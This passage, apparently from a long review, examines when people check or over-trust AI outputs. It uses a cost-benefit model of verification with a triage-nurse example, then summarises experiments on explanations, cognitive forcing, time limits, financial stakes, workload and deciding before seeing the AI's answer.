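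Because p is a belief, a nurse who overestimates the system will check too little by her own standards, however conscientious she is. The value of p can also vary between outputs, and a display that raises it for wrong outputs would direct effort to where it is useful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. When people saw the uncertainty of the output as a whole, they reported searching the internet in about 51% of cases where the AI was wrong and 40% where it was right. Without any uncertainty display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

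The nurse does the work of checking, but the patient suffers most of the loss, L. If she gave the patient's loss only a tenth of its true weight, the benefit of checking at p = 0.2 would fall from 8 to 0.8, and she would not check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models this split. In its model, a worker chooses how hard to verify by weighing success against her own effort, while her institution judges her by outcomes.

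The rule also leaves out the harm checking can do when the output is right. Suppose checking leads the nurse to replace 2% of right scores with wrong ones, and each such mistake also counts as a harm of 100. At p = 0.05, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9, which cancels nearly all of the benefit of 2. At p = 0.2, the expected harm is 1.6 and the benefit is 8.

People also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error rises steeply at first and then more slowly. In one example, a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, repairing a caught one takes 10 minutes, and finding one takes 5 minutes on average. Checking at the start then saves more time than it takes if more than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. A worker who knows the true error rate should keep checking until the chance that an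 error slips through falls to the same 0.85%.

So a better AI saves this worker time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until its error rate drops below 0.85%. The best checking time is about 16 minutes if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and about 9 minutes if it is wrong 5% of the time, and equally many errors slip through in both cases. Making errors twice as quick to find would halve the number that slip through. A worker who believes the error rate is 2% when it is 20% stops after about 4 minutes and lets errors through in 8.5% of cases.

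These results depend on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer. When he told the reviewer that the error rate in the drafts was a tenth of the true rate, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the documents, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

### Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of the cost-benefit account on people. Earlier experiments had mostly found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task itself. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an explanation that lists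 an estimate for each ingredient, because those estimates need checking too.

In the study, 731 online workers worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the workers also saw the AI's route to its exit, either as a highlighted line or as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The workers practised with feedback and then continued without it.

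The table's figures for the first four studies are differences in overreliance estimated by a statistical model, with 95% credible intervals, and are not percentage points. Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier studies as comparison groups, so the participant counts add up to more than 731.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether a highlighted route came with the suggestion | No clear effect of the route in small mazes (0.16, −1.68 to 2.17) or medium ones (0.92, −0.31 to 2.08); less overreliance in large ones (1.74, 0.89 to 2.76) |
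| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with highlights in medium mazes (1.63, 0.56 to 2.78) and large ones (1.63, 0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 286 | How plainly the route showed the AI's mistake | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus (0.93, 0.41 to 1.46) |
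| 5 | 76 | How much of a 100-credit reward people gave up to get the route | 17 credits more in medium mazes than small ones; 19 more for highlights than for written directions |

The first two studies support the account most directly. A highlighted route hardly helps in a small maze, which takes little work to solve, but in a large maze, following the line is far quicker than searching for the exit. In an exploratory analysis, the route also raised overall accuracy in the large mazes. Written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them step by step and did no better with them than with the suggestion alone.

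The third study shows how far overreliance can fall when a mistake is impossible to miss, but only 15 people saw the blue routes, and each got about three wrong suggestions. The fourth varied the benefit of being right. The fifth applied effort discounting to the explanations and found that people gave up more of their reward for a route when it saved more work. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

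The highlighted line changed two quantities in the rule at once. It lowered c, because following a line is quick, and it probably raised d, because wrong routes always crossed a wall and the line made the crossing easy to see. The experiments can't separate these effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such perfect explanations, and that their mazes were low-stakes and, for some participants, fun.

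### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare a path highlighted on a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate, a solution that takes a long time to find but little time to check. Even in a maze, such an explanation has limits. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the person can see that the AI's route fails but still has to find one that works.

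A small change to the task can remove most of the benefit. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which is nearest. They expect that showing the path to the AI's chosen exit would no longer help, because the person would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review cannot settle whether the review is favourable, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

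A triage score is more like the film review than the birthplace, because the nurse can confirm from the screen that the man's pulse is 72 but not that he will still be safe in two hours.

Recent experiments mostly fit the argument when the explanation exposes the error itself. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) asked people to find the faulty step in an AI's reasoning. They identified the exact step 85.2% of the time with an interactive version and 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people suggested solutions to shortest-path puzzles and suggested text corrections, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report that people in that study relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the solution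 than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw the complete solution.

Other experiments show that an explanation can make checking easier but lead people to miss more errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers to check against a document. Adding either the relevant passages or an AI-written explanation made them faster without reducing their overall accuracy. But the explanation led people to rely on the answers more and detect fewer of the AI's errors, while the passages led them to rely on the answers less. In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning from the AI increased overreliance and that highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

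The cost-benefit rule is consistent with this if a fluent explanation lowers both p and c. Suppose an explanation reduces c, the nurse's effort of checking, from 5 to 3, but also reduces her estimate of p, the chance of an error, from 20% to 5%. The expected benefit of checking falls from 8 to 2, which is less than the effort of 3, so she stops checking even though it has become easier.

Original evidence seems less likely to have that effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point to a question-answering study in which people opened the sources only 22–28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have helped by looking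 credible rather than by prompting people to check them.

Warren and colleagues removed that cue in their own experiment by hiding where the evidence came from. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the underlying documents with a click and had five minutes per claim. They rated this evidence the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had an explanation in ordinary language. So people will look at evidence they can open with a click, but an explanation can partly take its place.

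There is also a theoretical objection to the verifiability argument. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that verifiability is equivalent to usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the true answer. An explanation can also help indirectly. If a triage system tends to be wrong when it gives most weight to age, a nurse who knows this can distrust scores based mainly on age, even if she can't verify them. That seems right in principle, but she would have to know the pattern first.

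Knowledge may also explain an apparent conflict with the maze results. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, whose subtitle reports that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the reverse of the maze results. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, even in a large maze, but as the 2024 paper's main title suggests, a list of the features an AI considered is only useful to someone who already knows roughly what the answer should be.

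### Why people may give a token answer

Having to state a reason adds work but doesn't make the AI's output easier to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. That works only if people have no easier way to get past the requirement than checking the output.

The rule shows what happens when they can. Let t be the cost of writing a token reason without checking, and s the cost of writing an honest one after checking. Accepting at a glance now costs t, and checking costs c + s, so checking is worthwhile only if:

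p × d × L > c + s − t

If the two reasons take equal work, s and t cancel and the requirement has no effect on the choice, though everyone spends time writing. If the honest reason takes more work, the requirement discourages checking. For the nurse who believes that one score in five is wrong, checking has a benefit of 8 and takes 5 units of effort. If a token reason takes her 1 unit and an honest one takes 5, because she has to find words for what she noticed about the man's colour and stillness, the threshold for checking rises from 5 to 9. She would have checked without the requirement, but with it she has reason to write "vital signs within normal range" and skip the check.

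Few nurses would be this calculating, and the calculation ignores the chance that writing a reason makes the nurse notice an error. But it does help identify what a designer can change. Putting the medicines list next to the score lowers c, and letting the nurse tick "appearance" or "behaviour" instead of writing a sentence lowers s, though a tick box may lower t as well. Requiring a reason for accepting a score but not for changing it makes changing it the easier option, so the nurse may reject more scores that were right.

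Another approach is to ask a question that the AI's output does not answer. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, calls a task copyable if copying a correct AI verdict is enough to complete it correctly, and check-requiring if it isn't. In his example, an AI judges whether a trial in trained athletes supports a claim about people who don't exercise. People asked for their own verdict can copy the AI's, but people asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict have to work out that it studied the wrong people. For the triage score, "Why do you agree?" is copyable if the system displays its reasons, while "Which finding, if it were different, would make this patient more urgent?" usually isn't.

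Trattner has not yet tested the theory on people. He assumes that people answer seriously, but his question has four options, so a hurried person can guess. A question that can't be copied raises t, but it may also raise s.

There is little direct evidence on token answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appeared when a chatbot tried to steer people's choices in conversations about a trip and a work presentation. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with them. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With 150 people spread over five conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It gives no sign that the extra writing helped, and these percentages alone cannot show whether people thought before responding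 or wrote only to dismiss the warning.

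## How time limits, workload and stakes change acceptance

A nurse with a full waiting room has more reason to write a token answer than one with a single patient. Workload, time limits and high stakes change different parts of the rule that checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c.

Under a time limit, she takes in fewer facts before deciding, so checking is less likely to correct an error, and d falls. She may also stop adjusting too soon when she starts from an anchor, a first answer that pulls later judgements towards it. If the AI's triage score of 4 is her anchor and the evidence points to 2, she may get only as far as 3 before time runs out.

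A heavy workload sets no time limit for any one patient, but each minute she spends on one leaves less time for the others, which raises c, the burden of checking. Interruptions and unfinished cases also divide her attention, which lowers d. High stakes raise L, the loss that a correction avoids, so they should motivate her to check, but they can also make her anxious, and anxiety takes up attention.

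People who check less fall back on whatever answer they already have. If that answer is the AI's, they overrely on it and accept more wrong outputs, but if they formed their own view first, they may stick to it and reject correct outputs.

### Time limits

If people stop adjusting away from an AI's wrong answer too soon, they should stay closer to it when rushed. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction with 47 online participants in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They drew on a theory in which stopping early is sensible because adjusting takes time and effort, so people settle for an answer once it seems good enough.

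The participants predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students with feedback, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers had changed the AI's correct prediction to a wrong one. They chose cases of medium difficulty for this, which participants should have learned to judge for themselves.

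Participants rejected 48% of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions under both time limits. So extra time helped them catch the planted errors without making them more suspicious in general. But about a quarter of the other predictions were also wrong, and extra time seems to have done little to help participants catch those.

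The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of time than about anchoring. Participants saw the AI's prediction in every test case, so the experiment didn't measure how much extra time would have helped them without it. Fifteen more seconds to read ten facts would probably help even people who saw no prediction. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra rejections per second.

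In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When people could also see information about the AI's confidence, this allocation helped them reject its low-confidence errors. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as when the researchers spread the time evenly or at random.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in tissue images that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with a working AI system that was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

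On average, the AI reduced the error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had one.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when an expert working without AI put a sample on the correct side of the threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. There were 19 cases in the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 in the 280 made without one, so the time limit did not make automation bias more frequent. In another 29 estimates, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

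The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the share of wrong outputs that experts accepted. Some of the 38 cases could also be ordinary inconsistency, because experts who judge such percentages by eye may give a different answer two weeks later for no particular reason. No group estimated the images twice without AI to check for this.

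The countdown did increase the weight the experts gave to the AI. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then settled on 30% moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a regression on the two estimates, the coefficient for the AI's estimate similarly rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient for the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

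Among the cases of automation bias, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, though not more common. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because each average covers only 19 cases whose errors vary widely. If the cases are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

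There is better evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under the countdown, but this may have been sensible, because the estimates they made alone got worse. The countdown added 1.7 points of error when they worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI, although the difference between those two increases was not significant.

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit likewise left people following the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as before.

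### Money at stake

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared a time limit with a financial threat. It asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which people without AI help get right about 55% of the time. The workers gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. The AI was right on half of the 24 reviews.

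Workers earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For another third, they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. One group saw no explanation of the AI's answers. A second group saw highlights on the words that the AI associated with each verdict. The third group read an explanation from ChatGPT, which had no access to the AI's actual reasons and could argue for either verdict.

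Haduong and Smith measured how often workers who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice, and how often workers who started with a correct answer rejected wrong advice. The table shows how each pressure changed these rates.

| Explanation | Threat of losing money | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change in adopting right advice; less resistance to wrong advice (down 6%) | Little change in adopting right advice; less resistance to wrong advice |
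| Highlighted words | More adoption of right advice; no change in resistance to wrong advice | Less of both |
| ChatGPT text | Less adoption of right advice (down 5%); less resistance to wrong advice (down 8%) | Less of both, with both falls significant |

The time limit did raise overreliance here. Haduong and Smith attribute the damage to rushing, since workers took about 20 seconds per review under the limit and about 30 without it. One worker reported going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews. If everyone had done that, they would have adopted more right advice as well as more wrong advice. But workers in the two groups with explanations adopted less of the right advice, so the limit seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to follow it.

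Some participants may have run out of patience before they properly considered the AI's advice. They had already committed to an answer, so stopping early could leave them with their own mistake instead of the AI's. That would explain why they adopted correct advice less often, but not why they gave in to wrong advice more often.

As expected, the threat of losing money made workers spend more time: 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy barely changed. One explanation under the cost-benefit rule is that the threat raised L, but d stayed low because most people can't identify a deceptive review however long they study it.

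Caution could also lead to underreliance. Workers who scored as more risk-averse were less likely to adopt correct advice. This held for two measures of risk aversion, although they gave opposite results about which workers were cautious.

These results are rough because, with eight reviews under each kind of pressure, a typical worker saw only about two cases that counted towards each rate. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people who take longer over an output judge it better.

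In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues report that stakes did improve decisions. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

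In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants could ask for the AI's advice in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Each cell in the table shows the figure without stakes first, then the figure with stakes.

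| Measure | Study 2 (812 people) | Study 3 (843 people) | Study 4 (853 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |
| Right answers with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Declined with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Declined without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

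With money at stake, people asked for less advice and gave more right answers. In Study 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, they also overrode it more often. The stakes didn't change accuracy without AI in Studies 3 and 4, so the improvement came from how people handled the AI's advice, not from trying harder at the questions in general. Shaw and Nave's experiment didn't rule out that second explanation.

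Stakes reduced the harm from using AI but did not eliminate it. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, mostly because they declined far more often. In Study 2, the only one of the three to measure confidence, people with AI were about as confident with stakes (73.5 out of 100) as without them (75.9).

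Because the AI was nearly always wrong, someone who trusted it less would score higher even without getting better at spotting errors. The experiments therefore show that stakes can reduce w, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, but they don't show how stakes affect r, the share of right outputs that people accept.

### Workload

The evidence on workload is thinner, and much of it concerns acceptance in general rather than acceptance of wrong outputs. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which people served simulated customers and made recommendations. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* Some had advice from a good algorithm, some had advice from a worse one and some had none. Customers arrived faster for some participants than for others.

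Snyder and colleagues found that participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good, so they paid some attention to its quality. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the good one made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Advice saved time only when customers arrived quickly and the algorithm was good. In that condition, people increasingly defaulted to the advice in later rounds and worked especially fast.

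The effect may grow because people give up on checking as the queue gets longer, but an earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), attributes it to experience. Busy workers serve more customers, so they see more of the algorithm's advice and get more feedback on it. In the cost-benefit rule, they would lower p, their estimate of the chance of an error, because they have evidence that the algorithm works. Accepting more of a good algorithm's advice on that basis is a reasonable way to cope with a queue.

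Experience with an AI can lead to overreliance when people don't learn which outputs are wrong. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which summarises several experiments on AI-assisted decisions, reports that overreliance on an AI's recommendations grew with repeated use, even when people used it only briefly each time over a longer period. People often relied on the AI appropriately for easy decisions but overrelied on it much more for difficult ones. A heavy workload could therefore increase overreliance because people handle more outputs, even if they have just as much time for each.

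Interruptions are another part of workload. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that, in a simulation, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often people made errors from automation bias when they prescribed medicines. The interruptions may have been too easy to recover from, because participants had plenty of time to remember what they were doing and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. The researchers caution that more demanding competing tasks on a real ward might have had a different effect.

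An AI can also add to the workload. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool that flags bleeding in the brain. A third (22 of 65) agreed that the time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said it shortened their reading time. More of them thought it might stop them missing a subtle bleed on a busy shift. They were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them than when it didn't, which suggests that busy radiologists will not necessarily accept an alert they disagree with. However, the survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often respondents accepted wrong outputs.

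Generative AI can increase workload by producing more for people to review. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times opinion piece in The Straits Times, cites an eight-month study at an American technology company. The study found sharply higher productivity, along with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". If a company requires its engineers to approve each piece of AI-written code, the added work may make each approval less careful.

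### From the laboratory to the ward

Countdowns differ from the time pressure that most professionals face. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with a queue can hurry through the easy specimens and save time for the hard ones. A 10-second countdown prevents that, so it may do more harm than a queue with the same average pace.

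In other ways, real work is more demanding than the experiments. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* cites an estimate that an average radiologist must interpret an image every three to four seconds through an eight-hour day. A single scan can contain hundreds of similar images, so this is not the time per patient, but the pace is still demanding over a whole shift. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites estimates that doubling the rate of examinations increases errors of omission by 25%, and that interruptions can come every 4 to 12 minutes. None of these figures measure how radiologists respond to AI. The student-prediction and hotel-review experiments each took about half an hour, too short to reproduce the fatigue of a long shift.

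Laboratory stakes are even further from real ones. Stakes of a few cents can show whether people take more care when errors cost them money, but a clinician's mistake can kill a patient, and rejecting an AI output can bring her into conflict with colleagues. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who objected to giving fluids to a patient with damaged kidneys after an AI-generated alert. Hospital protocol had turned the alert into an order, so his objection came across as defiance. The high stakes gave him a reason to resist the alert and everyone else a reason to act on it quickly. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug instead.

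Time limits have raised overreliance more clearly than workload or stakes have, but only in some tasks. They raised it with the hotel reviews, and people with less time caught fewer of the planted errors about students, but wrong outputs misled pathologists and puzzle-solvers about as often with a time limit as without one. Heavy workload made people accept more advice in the customer-service experiment, but it is unclear whether it made them accept more wrong advice. Financial stakes reduced overreliance when people answered the film questions, but with the hotel reviews they made people slower without making them more accurate.

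The case for requiring people to reason starts from the premise that people under pressure often accept outputs without checking them. This premise is too broad, because high stakes tend to make people check more. A clinician who still accepts a wrong output when a patient's life depends on it probably has enough reason to check but lacks the time, attention or evidence to find the error.

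## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A nurse who sees the AI's triage score before she examines the patient may never form her own view. A decide-first procedure makes her record her score before she sees the AI's.

Deciding first could help for several reasons. She has her own answer to compare with the AI's. She examines the patient before seeing the AI's score, so it can't anchor her judgment during the examination. If the two scores differ, she may also want to know why. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, expected people to study an AI's explanation more closely when it contradicted an answer they had already given.

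But her own score can become an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision. They don't like to waste the effort they have put in, they look for evidence that they were right, and they feel uncomfortable contradicting themselves. In one study it cites, people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing improved the results. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

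Careful comparison and stubbornness both reduce overreliance. A nurse who compares her own score with the AI's will reject a bad AI score, but so will a nurse who never changes her mind. They differ when the AI is right and the nurse's first score is wrong, because only the careful nurse switches.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. Doctors already used forms of it, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In the experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, from separate lists of about ten. The best answer replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour.

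A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which contained few. Three designs were meant to make the workers think before they accepted a suggestion:

- Decide-first: the worker chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change the answer.
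- Waiting: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis in the meantime.
- On-demand advice: the suggestion appeared only if the worker clicked a button. Earlier research had found that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Both listed four substitutes and estimated how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In another condition, workers had no AI. Each worker completed twelve scored meals in each of two conditions, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve.

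The table shows how often people found the main source of carbohydrates. It combines the two ordinary designs under "plain explanations" and the other three under "forcing".

| Meals | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is an estimate, because the published tables have no separate figures for the meals where the AI was right. With plain explanations, people found the source in 56% of all meals and in 8% of those where the AI was wrong, which made up a quarter of the total. Their accuracy on the other meals was therefore about (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%. For the forcing designs, the same calculation gives (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%.

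Forcing reduced overreliance but seems to have made people reject more correct suggestions. The size of the fall in acceptance of correct suggestions is uncertain, because rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere between about 3 and 7 points, and each average also has a sampling error of two or three points.

The 19-point gain applied to a quarter of the meals and the 5-point loss to the other three quarters, so overall accuracy was only one point higher with forcing, which was not a significant difference. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and forcing had changed people's accuracy by the same amounts, they would have done 2.6 points worse overall with forcing. Both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, since the AI alone found the source in 75% of meals.

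When the AI was wrong, people also did far worse with forcing than with no AI (27% compared with 49%). With forcing, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64% with plain explanations.

These results don't show the effect of deciding first by itself. The analysis combined all three forcing designs after finding no significant differences between them, but only about 44 people used each design on average, so a substantial difference could have gone undetected. Waiting for advice or asking for it may work differently from deciding first, since neither requires people to commit to an answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot also gave advice only on demand, and people who consulted it still adopted most of its wrong answers.

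### Liking and need for cognition

The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the designs slightly less (3.72 versus 3.91) and liked them slightly less (3.62 versus 3.78), but these two differences were not statistically significant.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it protects people from errors. This evidence is only correlational, though, and someone who distrusts a system for any reason will probably ignore more of its wrong suggestions. Even so, people may avoid a safeguard they dislike or find ways around it.

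They also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They measured need for cognition with four questions and split the workers at the median score. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong, with plain explanations and with forcing.

| Outcome | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the main source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
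| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |

All three changes were statistically significant for people with a high need for cognition, but only the first was significant for the others. People with a high need for cognition also did better at the task in general. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

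The data don't fully support that conclusion. Forcing helped both groups find the main source by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points. The gains differed more clearly for the complete answer, at 9 and 3 points. The analysis tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that forcing affected them differently. People with a high need for cognition had also followed more wrong suggestions to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

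People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations. Their trust ratings fell from 3.89 with plain explanations to 3.56 with forcing, and their liking from 3.75 to 3.44. Ratings from people with a low need for cognition did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers might therefore be able to use stricter measures with people who are less inclined to think hard.

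### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Before 2022, most studies comparing deciding first with seeing the AI's answer first used lay people. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found a slight gain from deciding first and another that found no difference. They ran their own comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

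The eight radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of the number on which they and the AI had disagreed. This reluctance to revise lowered their accuracy, because the AI matched the correct answer (the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists) on 94% of findings, while their final judgements matched it on 90%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first matched it on 91%.

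The trade-off appeared in findings that radiologists tend to agree about, where the majority verdict is most reliable. For these findings, deciding first was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and lower accuracy when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

Whether radiologists decided before or after seeing the AI's answer mattered less for findings that need immediate care. When the AI flagged such a finding, the radiologists also marked it 65% of the time if they had decided first and 67% if they had seen the AI's answer first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 65% and 76%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings regardless of the order. If so, requiring experts to decide first adds least when they already look carefully on their own.

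Deciding first took about as long on average (191 seconds per image compared with 189), perhaps because radiologists who did so often spent little time on the AI's verdicts once these appeared. They called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt more strongly that it slowed them down. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had marked a finding and the AI hadn't (6% compared with 11%). Most of these differences are imprecise because one group had eight people and the other had eleven. The radiologists also had only one image of each dog and no medical history.

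### Doctors and a failing AI

While the veterinary radiologists may have held on to their first answers too firmly, people in a newer experiment gave theirs up too easily. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

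The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. In the last block, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants classified each sound and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, then did both again afterwards. The other half saw the recommendation just before they heard the sound. All participants could replay the sounds as often as they liked and had no time limit.

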